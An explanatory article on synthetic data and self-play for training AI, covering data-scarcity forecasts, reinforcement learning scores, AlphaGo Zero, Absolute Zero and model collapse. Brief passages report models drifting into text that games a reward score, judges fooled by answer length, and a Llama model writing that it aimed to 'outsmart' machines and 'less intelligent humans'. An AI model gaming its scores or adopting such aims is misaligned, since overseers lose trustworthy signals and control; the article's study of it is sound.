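# Synthetic data and self-play as training data for AI, and what keeps them tied to the real world

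## What synthetic data and self-play are, and why developers want them

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program produces. Real data is a record of people or the world, such as human-written text, human games or sensor readings. Developers have used synthetic data since at least the 1980s. In 1987 the developers of Navlab, an autonomous road vehicle, trained it partly on 1,200 artificial road images. In 1993 researchers fitted a statistical model to 60,000 handwritten digits, used it to generate over a million new ones, and trained a better digit reader on them. Self-play is training in which a model produces its own experience, either by playing against copies of itself or by setting problems for those copies to solve.

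Both ideas now matter most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data "a standard component in training large language models". They generated over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it for their experiments.

### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token the author wrote. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts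 the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss.

After training on trillions of tokens, the model approximates the distribution of its training text. A distribution describes what can occur and how often. Its tails are the rare cases, such as an obscure disease, a minority dialect, or an exception to a legal rule. A sample easily misses them. If one document in ten thousand mentions a certain disease, a random sample of ten thousand documents has about a 37% chance of never mentioning it.

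A model fresh from pre-training continues text well but is not reliably helpful or correct. The second stage, post-training, refines it, partly on worked examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which means training on scores. One common form is group relative policy optimization, and it works roughly like this. The model receives a problem and writes a group of answers to it, say eight. Something scores each answer. The program subtracts the group's average score from each individual score,

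$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) It then adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that two of the eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems therefore have to sit near the edge of what the model can do.

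The model wrote those eight answers itself, so training on their scores already means training on synthetic data. Only the score ties this training to anything outside the model. For some tasks, the score comes from a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects a generated item, such as a proof checker, a code interpreter, a stronger model, or a person. For others, it comes from a reward model, which developers train on preference data, the records of which outputs people judged better.

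A model under this kind of pressure can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers often restrain it with a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the model in training and $Q$ is a reference, usually a frozen copy from before the scoring began. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows quickly when $P$ assigns substantial probability to outputs that are very unlikely under $Q$. A multiple of the divergence is subtracted from the score, so moving away from the reference helps the model only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. This keeps the model near its starting point, which is useful only if that starting point was sound.

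### Why text became a constraint

Larger models need more text. A standard rule is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The supply of human writing grows much more slowly.

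The best-known estimate of when the two would collide also comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, some 250 billion web pages. Assuming about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that is junk, but they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without a significant loss of performance, which would leave roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. They also allowed for up to a fivefold gain from training on the same text more than once.

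In a June summary under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion). They forecast that developers will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. A simple calculation roughly reproduces that median. The largest datasets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion. They estimate that the stock itself grows by at most 10% a year.

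That forecast depends on developers' choices. Many of them "overtrain", meaning they use a smaller model and more text than the rule above recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. On the 2024 projections, overtraining by a factor of five brings full use of the stock forward to 2027, and a factor of a hundred brings it forward to 2025. In the 2022 version of the forecast, high-quality text ran out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues pushed the date back because later work had found that carefully filtered web pages could beat curated books and papers as training data, and that repeating text did little harm. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes over the same text do almost no harm, but that the gains from further passes shrink quickly.

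Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that leading researchers have publicly declared the pool of high-quality human text exhausted, a state they call "peak data". The most recent assessment, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), is more measured. This essay of 8 September, from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, claims that limits on the quantity and quality of data are "already somewhat reducing" the gains from larger pre-training runs. It argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good text on the internet, and that reinforcement learning compensated for the shortfall.

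Neither source backs its claim with a measurement, and outsiders would struggle to make one because, according to Stanford HAI, several of the largest developers no longer disclose how much data they use. Where figures exist, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, well short of 300 trillion. It seems more likely that developers are getting diminishing returns from good text than that they have used all the available text.

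The shortage is also uneven across languages. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content worldwide, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. New web text is also no longer a safe source of human writing. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite which found that AI generated more than half of newly published online content from January 2025. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used only web archives from before 2023 for the natural text in its experiments.

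Developers need better and more varied data as well as more of it. Forethought distinguishes quantity (more of the same), quality (the same skills, better demonstrated) and coverage (skills that the existing data doesn't show at all). For example, the web is full of finished financial spreadsheets but has very little that shows an expert building one step by step. Synthetic data appeals to developers because it might supply any of these on demand.

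### What each method takes from outside the model

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output gets no new information about the world. Grounding is the dependence of the training signal on something outside the model, such as rules, documents, measurements or human judgments. Methods of generating data differ mainly in what they use for grounding.

In rewriting, a developer gives a model a human document, such as a web page, and asks for the same material in another form. Roberts and colleagues used FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical expositions in their experiments. The facts come from the original document, although the model can add mistakes or knowledge of its own.

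Copying a stronger model is usually called distillation, and the stronger model is the outside source. A developer might collect the step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 produces and train a smaller model to imitate it. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a training corpus made entirely of synthetic text, points out that the developer controls little beyond the question and that unchecked errors can pass into the data. The smaller model may improve a great deal, but the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to copy.

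A developer can also let the model write freely and keep only the answers that pass a check. For example, the model might write ten programs for one exercise. An interpreter runs them against a set of tests, and the developer trains on the three that pass. The model writes all the text, and the only outside information is a verdict on each answer, perhaps a single bit, whose reliability depends on the tests.

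Self-play under fixed rules goes further, because the model also generates the situations it learns from. In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. In self-play for language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed studies of this kind and found them concentrated in areas such as code and mathematics, where a compiler or a symbolic checker can determine whether an answer is right, much as the rules of Go determine who has won.

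Finally, simulation relies on a program in which people have described how some part of the world behaves. A robot can practise grasping in a physics simulator thousands of times before it touches a real cup. The labels are exact because the program placed every object, but they describe the simulated cup, and a real cup may differ from it, for example by being wetter.

In practice, developers combine these methods. *It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. Most of its questions and answers rewrite passages from those articles, but the models that write them were trained on a stronger model's output. For arithmetic, the pipeline takes about 3,000 problem templates, changes the numbers at random and recomputes each solution symbolically. One dataset can therefore take its facts from documents,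 its manner of reasoning from another model and its arithmetic answers from symbolic computation.

### Validity, and how data loses it

Synthetic data is valid to the extent that what a model learns from it is true of the real world. It can fail in three separate ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The most obvious failure in synthetic data is an incorrect example, such as a wrong date, a proof with a gap, or a program that crashes. A good verifier, where one exists, can catch these errors.

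Data can also mislead a model when every item is true, because rare cases are missing. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each without any examples, and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of meaning a set contains. The two most varied models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1, while a reference pool of just 175 human-written instructions scored 20.0. The exact numbers depend on how one measures similarity of meaning, but the gap is large. It can be fixed, since the score rose to 29.1 when the researchers let a model draw on the whole pool as seed material. Missing cases can also teach a model that it should always answer, if every question in a corpus has a confident answer in the source passage. In SYNTH, 20% of the items therefore call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

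The remaining failure is that training can raise a model's score without improving what the developer wanted the score to measure. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 items, 50 each for length, formatting and tone, to test whether these surface features would mislead them as judges of quality. Without written criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With criteria, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. All nine improved, though the set is too small for the differences between individual models to mean much. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts may learn to raise its score by writing longer answers.

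Researchers disagree about how serious these failures are and whether they limit how far the approach can go. Some think a model with a reliable source of scores can generate unlimited experience of its own and stop using human data, as happened in Go. Others think models trained on model output lose accuracy and variety with each generation, a decline known as model collapse, and that only a supply of real data prevents it. An intermediate view is that synthetic data mainly reworks what people have already recorded, so it extends the supply of human data without replacing it.

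## The view that self-generated experience can replace human data

The best evidence that a program can learn without human examples comes from board games, especially Go. The game has about $10^{170}$ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, so no computer can search it exhaustively. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, dealt with this partly by imitating people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo trained on 30 million positions from expert games, improved through self-play, and beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

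People who hold this view think that human examples limit a program as well as help it. The computer scientist Satinder Singh said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) that if a program learns by imitating people, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans". Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, add that human knowledge of a problem may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. They write that their program could learn from the strongest player in the world, AlphaGo itself.

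### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero begins with a neural network whose parameters are random, so its outputs are initially noise. The network takes a board position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each legal move, and $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

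The program doesn't simply play the move that the network rates highest. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores 1,600 continuations from the current position. In each one the program works its way down a tree of possible moves, and at every position it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result the search has found so far after that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The formula favours moves that have had good results, that the network rated as probable, or that the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network there and uses the resulting $v$ to update the averages along the path. After 1,600 continuations, each move's share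 of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

The search's move probabilities are usually better than the network's own, because the search examines positions that could follow. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1. The search tries the first move, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on the second, raising that move's probability to 0.75.

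The program plays both sides of the game in this way until it ends, and the rules determine the winner. It records the result as $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in the network's prediction of who would win, and the second penalises differences between its move probabilities and those from the search. The last term discourages very large parameters. The second term is the same kind of loss that a language model minimises in pre-training, except that the target comes from the search instead of being a word that a person wrote. In the example above, training would raise the neglected move's probability from 0.1 towards 0.75.

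A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better targets, and the cycle repeats. As a safeguard, a newly trained network took over generating games only if it won at least 55% of test games against the current best one.

### What the game programs achieved

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had defeated the world's top-ranked player. Both losing programs had begun their training on human games.

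DeepMind changed several things at once, however, so the score of 100 to 0 does not isolate the effect of removing human data. AlphaGo Zero also used one network instead of two, took only the stones on the board as input, and did not play the fast random games that the older program had used to judge positions.

In a fairer comparison, described in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), DeepMind trained one network on games by strong human players and another by self-play. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours and ended up about 500 points ahead in Elo rating, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 95%. After about 15 hours, the self-play network was also better at predicting who had won games between people, but it never became as good as the other network at predicting which moves people would make.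 Supporters of this view would expect self-play to produce a network that plays better than people but not like them, as it did here.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested whether the method worked beyond Go. They applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They removed a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws, and updated the network continuously instead of using the 55% test. They used the same settings for all three games, except for one noise setting, which they scaled to the number of legal moves.

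AlphaZero played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against a leading program. In chess it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and in shogi it beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. In Go it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. AlphaZero also found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing which positions to examine.

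AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but those hours used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. In each full training run, it learned from about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats, nearly a hundred times the number of human positions the original AlphaGo learned from. Later work greatly reduced the computation that self-play needs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) presents KataGo, which also starts from random play. It surpassed Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work after the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computation on a single graphics chip, compared with 74 years for Facebook's program.

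DeepMind used the same learning method for each game but trained a separate network each time, and skill at one game did not carry over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Why the loop stays tied to the game

A language model that trains on its own unfiltered text has nothing to correct its errors. AlphaGo Zero also trains entirely on its own output, yet its errors don't build up, and this difference needs explaining.

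Self-play can replace human data in Go partly because the rules of the game provide an exact simulator. When the search considers placing a stone, the program computes precisely what the board will look like afterwards, so the simulated game can't diverge from the real one. The network may badly misjudge a position, but it can't make an illegal move or put a captured stone back on the board.

The winner is also a fact independent of the network. If the network gives Black a high chance of winning but White wins, the term $(z-v)^2$ becomes large and training corrects the estimate. A program trained only on its own estimates of who was ahead could become more and more confident in a mistake.

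Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Evenly matched players each win about half the time, which is when a result is most informative. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so he can't tell his better moves from his worse ones. The same is true of a language model that gets every answer in a group wrong. AlphaGo Zero's opponent improves as it does, so nobody has to prepare harder training material.

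The underlying reason data is effectively unlimited in Go is that the rules already determine the best moves in every position, so finding them takes only computation. Self-play uses that computation to work out what the rules imply. It could not work out a drug's side effects in the same way, because they don't follow from any set of rules a programmer could write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that AlphaGo Zero needs a huge amount of data and can generate it only because it has a perfect model of the game, so applying the method to problems without such a model is far from trivial.

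Even in Go, self-play corrects mistakes only in the kinds of positions it reaches, and researchers have found unusual strategies that beat very strong Go programs.

### What theory guarantees, and for which games

Go and chess belong to a class of games for which mathematicians have strong results. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let $A$ be a table of what the first player wins for each pair of strategies, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players choose among their strategies. The minimax theorem states that

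$$\max_x \min_y\; x^{\top} A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\; x^{\top} A\, y$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against the best possible reply, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Since they are equal, the game has a definite value, and each player has a strategy that secures it. A pair of such strategies forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

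*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that a player with an optimal strategy has no need to adapt to the opponent, so a program that has only ever played itself can still be prepared for an unfamiliar one. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as Go, where both players see everything. That proof applies to an idealised learner, whereas a real network has a limited size and visits a tiny fraction of positions. The theorem therefore shows what self-play tends towards but does not guarantee that any particular program has reached it.

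The guarantee weakens when players can't see each other's choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to the latest version of itself will cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. A human who knows its current choice can beat it. The usual remedy is to average over the whole history of play. In two-player zero-sum games, this leads towards a safe strategy, which in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time.

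With more players, or with interests that partly coincide, even averaging may not help. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A program practising against itself will settle on one side and pass safely every time. If it then meets a program that settled on the other side, they crash, although each is following an equilibrium strategy. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) calls such strategies "vulnerable". It also finds that strategies learned through self-play can still work against new opponents if the multiplayer game is close enough to a set of separate two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

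Most human activities are more like driving than like Go. Teaching, negotiating and writing software for a customer all involve other people's conventions and goals, which a program can't work out by playing against itself. Self-play has sometimes produced useful skills in such areas and may do so again, but the theoretical guarantee that applies to Go doesn't extend to them.

### The "Era of Experience"

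David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, thinks the lesson of Go extends well beyond games. In an April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They also argue that human data can't contain what people haven't discovered, such as new theorems or technologies, so a system that learns only from people will struggle to go beyond them. As an early example of learning from experience instead, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics largely by generating proofs for a computer to check.

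Silver and Sutton propose replacing human data with the experience of agents, AI systems that act and observe the results. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, these agents would keep adapting over months or years instead of being trained once, and would plan using world models, internal simulations that predict the consequences of their actions. Silver and Sutton expect the data from this experience to eventually far exceed the human data that today's systems learn from.

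Silver and Sutton also propose basing rewards on what happens in the environment after someone acts on an answer. They object to preference data because people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and can't reward a good idea if they don't recognise its value. A health assistant's reward might instead depend on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. People would still state the goal, and their feedback would adjust which measurements count and how much.

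Silver and Sutton argue against relying on human data, but their agents would still learn from real data, such as heart rates and exam results. An agent that learned from these would be grounded, possibly better grounded than a model trained on text. But it would lose much of what made Go easy. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while data on one night's sleep takes a whole night to collect. Winning is also exactly the goal in Go, whereas a low heart rate is only a sign of fitness, and some drugs lower it without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback can correct a badly chosen measurement. That may well work for errors users notice, but it brings back human judgment where the system needs it most.

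Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, registered in November 2025, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises early reports of a funding round of about $1 billion, potentially the largest first round ever for a European start-up. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, a Dutch news item, reports that the company eventually raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Google and the British state's AI fund.

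Ineffable Intelligence named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it gave six new hires the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It does not appear to have published any results yet. The funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, but it is not evidence that the approach works outside games.

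### Absolute Zero: self-play with a code interpreter

In *Absolute Zero*, a well-known attempt to follow AlphaZero's example with language models, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the human-collected questions and answers that developers normally use in reinforcement learning. They had one model both propose problems and solve them, and used a Python interpreter as the verifier.

Every problem consists of a program $p$, an input $i$ and an output $o$, where $o = p(i)$. Take a short program that returns the smallest number in a list. With the input [4, 2, 9], its output is 2. By hiding different parts of this triplet, Zhao and colleagues get three kinds of task:

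- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that would produce it. Any list whose smallest number is 2 counts as correct, because the interpreter simply runs the program on the proposed input and compares outputs.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter also tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen, so a program that just memorises the examples will fail.

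For deduction and abduction, the proposer is given a few earlier problems and instructed to write a program and input that differ from them. The interpreter runs the program. The system rejects the problem if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different outputs on two runs. The last check excludes random programs, which have no single right answer to check against. The output of a valid program becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't need to solve its own problem. For induction, the proposer writes new inputs and a description for an existing program, and the interpreter computes the outputs. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

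The solver scores 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's score depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Further penalties apply to wrong answers and bad formatting. A problem that the solver always or never solves earns nothing. With eight attempts, a problem solved four times earns 0.5, and a problem solved once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the hardest problems that the solver occasionally gets right earn the most. Neither score depends on whether anyone would want the problem solved.

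The main experiments started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters, and from Coder, a version with further training on code. The table compares them with models that other groups trained on curated problems. The overall score is the mean of the code and mathematics averages.

| Training method | Starting model | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
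|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| None | Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero's Coder model, which needs no curated problems, beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall, but the two started from different models. When both start from the general model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, is ahead by the same margin. Self-generated problems therefore came close to matching curated ones but didn't clearly surpass them.

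The gain in mathematics is more striking because Absolute Zero trained only on code. Its mathematics average rose by 10.9 points when it started from the general model and by 15.2 when it started from Coder. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models that other groups trained on curated code problems. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because four of those six models started from a version of Qwen that was already good at mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from Coder gained about 4 points, which is still far below 15.2, so the method seems to improve general reasoning in a way that ordinary code training does not.

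Zhao and colleagues also retrained the general model with one component missing at a time to see which parts of the method matter. Using deduction tasks alone cut the overall score from 46.8 to 43.3, and withholding the earlier problems from the proposer cut it to 43.8. Training the proposer to set better problems, the idea that sounds most like AlphaZero, contributed the least in these tests. When they kept the proposer but stopped training it, the score fell only to 45.4, so about four-fifths of the improvement over the untrained model remained.

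The paper claims that the loop can repeat indefinitely, but the runs were too short to establish this. On tasks like those in training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off. Later self-play systems for language models have also had problems.

The interpreter also checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. A Llama model trained with the method once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this and similar outputs as a sign that such systems still need human oversight.

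### Whether "zero data" is really zero

One objection to the name Absolute Zero is that the system starts from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. It also depends on an interpreter that people wrote. On this view, the system uses a great deal of human data but adds no more in its final stage of training.

Zhao and colleagues use "zero" in a narrower sense. Researchers already used the word for reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Those methods still needed human-collected questions and answers, which Absolute Zero does without. The claim therefore concerns only post-training, and the paper lists a pre-trained model as the algorithm's first requirement. Zhao and colleagues present the interpreter as the method's main strength because it gives the model external feedback.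 AlphaGo Zero similarly had the rules of Go, and people still accept that it learned without human games.

The reply about the interpreter is convincing. The reply about pre-training is accurate as a definition, but the training loop still needs human text to get started. AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because random legal moves still produce a finished game with a winner, which gives it something to learn from. A language model with random parameters would produce strings of unrelated tokens, and the interpreter would reject nearly all of them.

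The starting model probably supplies much of the final ability as well. Absolute Zero's gains grew with the size of that model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A weaker Llama model gained only 3.2 points. Since the interpreter never checked a competition mathematics problem, the models must have acquired much of the mathematics they needed before self-play began. Practice on code may have taught them to apply that mathematics more carefully.

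Supporters can respond that AlphaGo learned from human games but AlphaGo Zero did without them, and that pre-training on human data may turn out to be a similar temporary aid. This is possible for subjects like programming and formal mathematics, where rules determine what is correct. It is much less plausible for language or facts about the world. A model could run programs forever without learning the French word for "dog", because that depends on what French speakers say.

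## The view that models trained on their own output degrade

A model that learned French only from another model's French would also learn that model's mistakes. Some researchers think that such mistakes build up from one model to the next, and that rare material disappears first. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known statement of this view in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They were concerned that as the web fills with the output of language models, each new model learns partly from earlier ones, whether or not anyone intended that.

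"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" divides model collapse into two phases. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and usually has much less variety. The early phase is easy to miss. If a model loses all information about a category that makes up 1% of a test's questions, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

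### Three sources of error

In each generation, a developer fits a model to a dataset, then samples a new dataset from the model. Shumailov and colleagues identify three kinds of error in this cycle.

- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples, which never match their source exactly. Shumailov and colleagues consider this the primary source, and it would disappear if samples were infinitely large.
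- **Functional expressivity error** comes from the limits of the model class. Suppose the data cluster around 0 and around 10, and someone fits a single bell curve to them. The curve will peak at 5, where there were no data, and the next dataset will be full of fives. On its own, this error happens only once, because a second bell curve can match the first one perfectly.
- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, such as the biases of the method that adjusts the parameters. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

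The errors can also interact. A more flexible model may fit the true distribution better, but it may also reproduce more of the random quirks of its sample and pass them on to the next model.

All machine learning involves errors like these, but here they accumulate because each model is trained on the previous model's errors as if they were facts about the world. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters. The sample size determines the length of each step, the estimation procedure determines its direction, and nothing pulls the parameters back to their starting point.

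### Two small examples

Suppose a model gives some category a probability of 1%, and the next model trains on 100 samples from it. The chance that none of the samples belongs to the category is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the category is missing from the sample, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will give it a probability of zero. Neither that model nor its successors will ever generate an example of it. If the category survives the first generation, it faces a similar risk in the next. The overall chance that the category has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

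This loss doesn't show up in the average, because sampling favors no category and the category's expected share stays at exactly 1% in every generation. But if someone ran 1,000 separate chains of models, the category would eventually vanish from about 990 of them and be the only one left in the other ten or so. Shumailov and colleagues prove that every such chain ends with a single category, and that each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

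The second example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has just two parameters: a mean and a variance, which measures spread. The standard way to fit one is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the sample most probable. For $n$ samples with average $\bar{x}$, the fitted variance and its expected value are

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

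The variance estimate is slightly too small because it is based on distances from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. With 100 samples, the model loses 1% of its variance per generation on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the shortfall and keeps the average variance constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in a chain still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but rises and falls of equal size don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in almost every chain, while a few chains with very large variance keep the average constant. The mean also drifts, so a chain ends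 as a narrow spike that is probably away from the original mean.

Collapse is certain in these simple examples, but it can be very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations a Gaussian takes to lose its spread grows in proportion to the sample size, and that the time a model takes to forget a word grows in proportion to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus. By their bound, a word that occurred 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 generations.

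This is reassuring for common words but not for the tails. A fact that occurs only once faces the same 37% risk of disappearing in the first generation, even in an enormous corpus. The calculation also leaves out errors from the model class and the training procedure. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that a biased estimation procedure speeds up collapse.

Both examples also assume that each model trains only on samples from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues start from a more general formula for the distribution that supplies the next dataset:

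$$p_{i+1} = \alpha\, p_{\theta_{i+1}} + \beta\, p_i + \gamma\, p_0$$

Here $p_{\theta_{i+1}}$ is the newest model, $p_i$ is the previous generation's data, $p_0$ is the original data, and the three weights add up to 1. Their proofs set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to zero, which removes all the older data. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes an error in the original article, which named the wrong pair of weights here.

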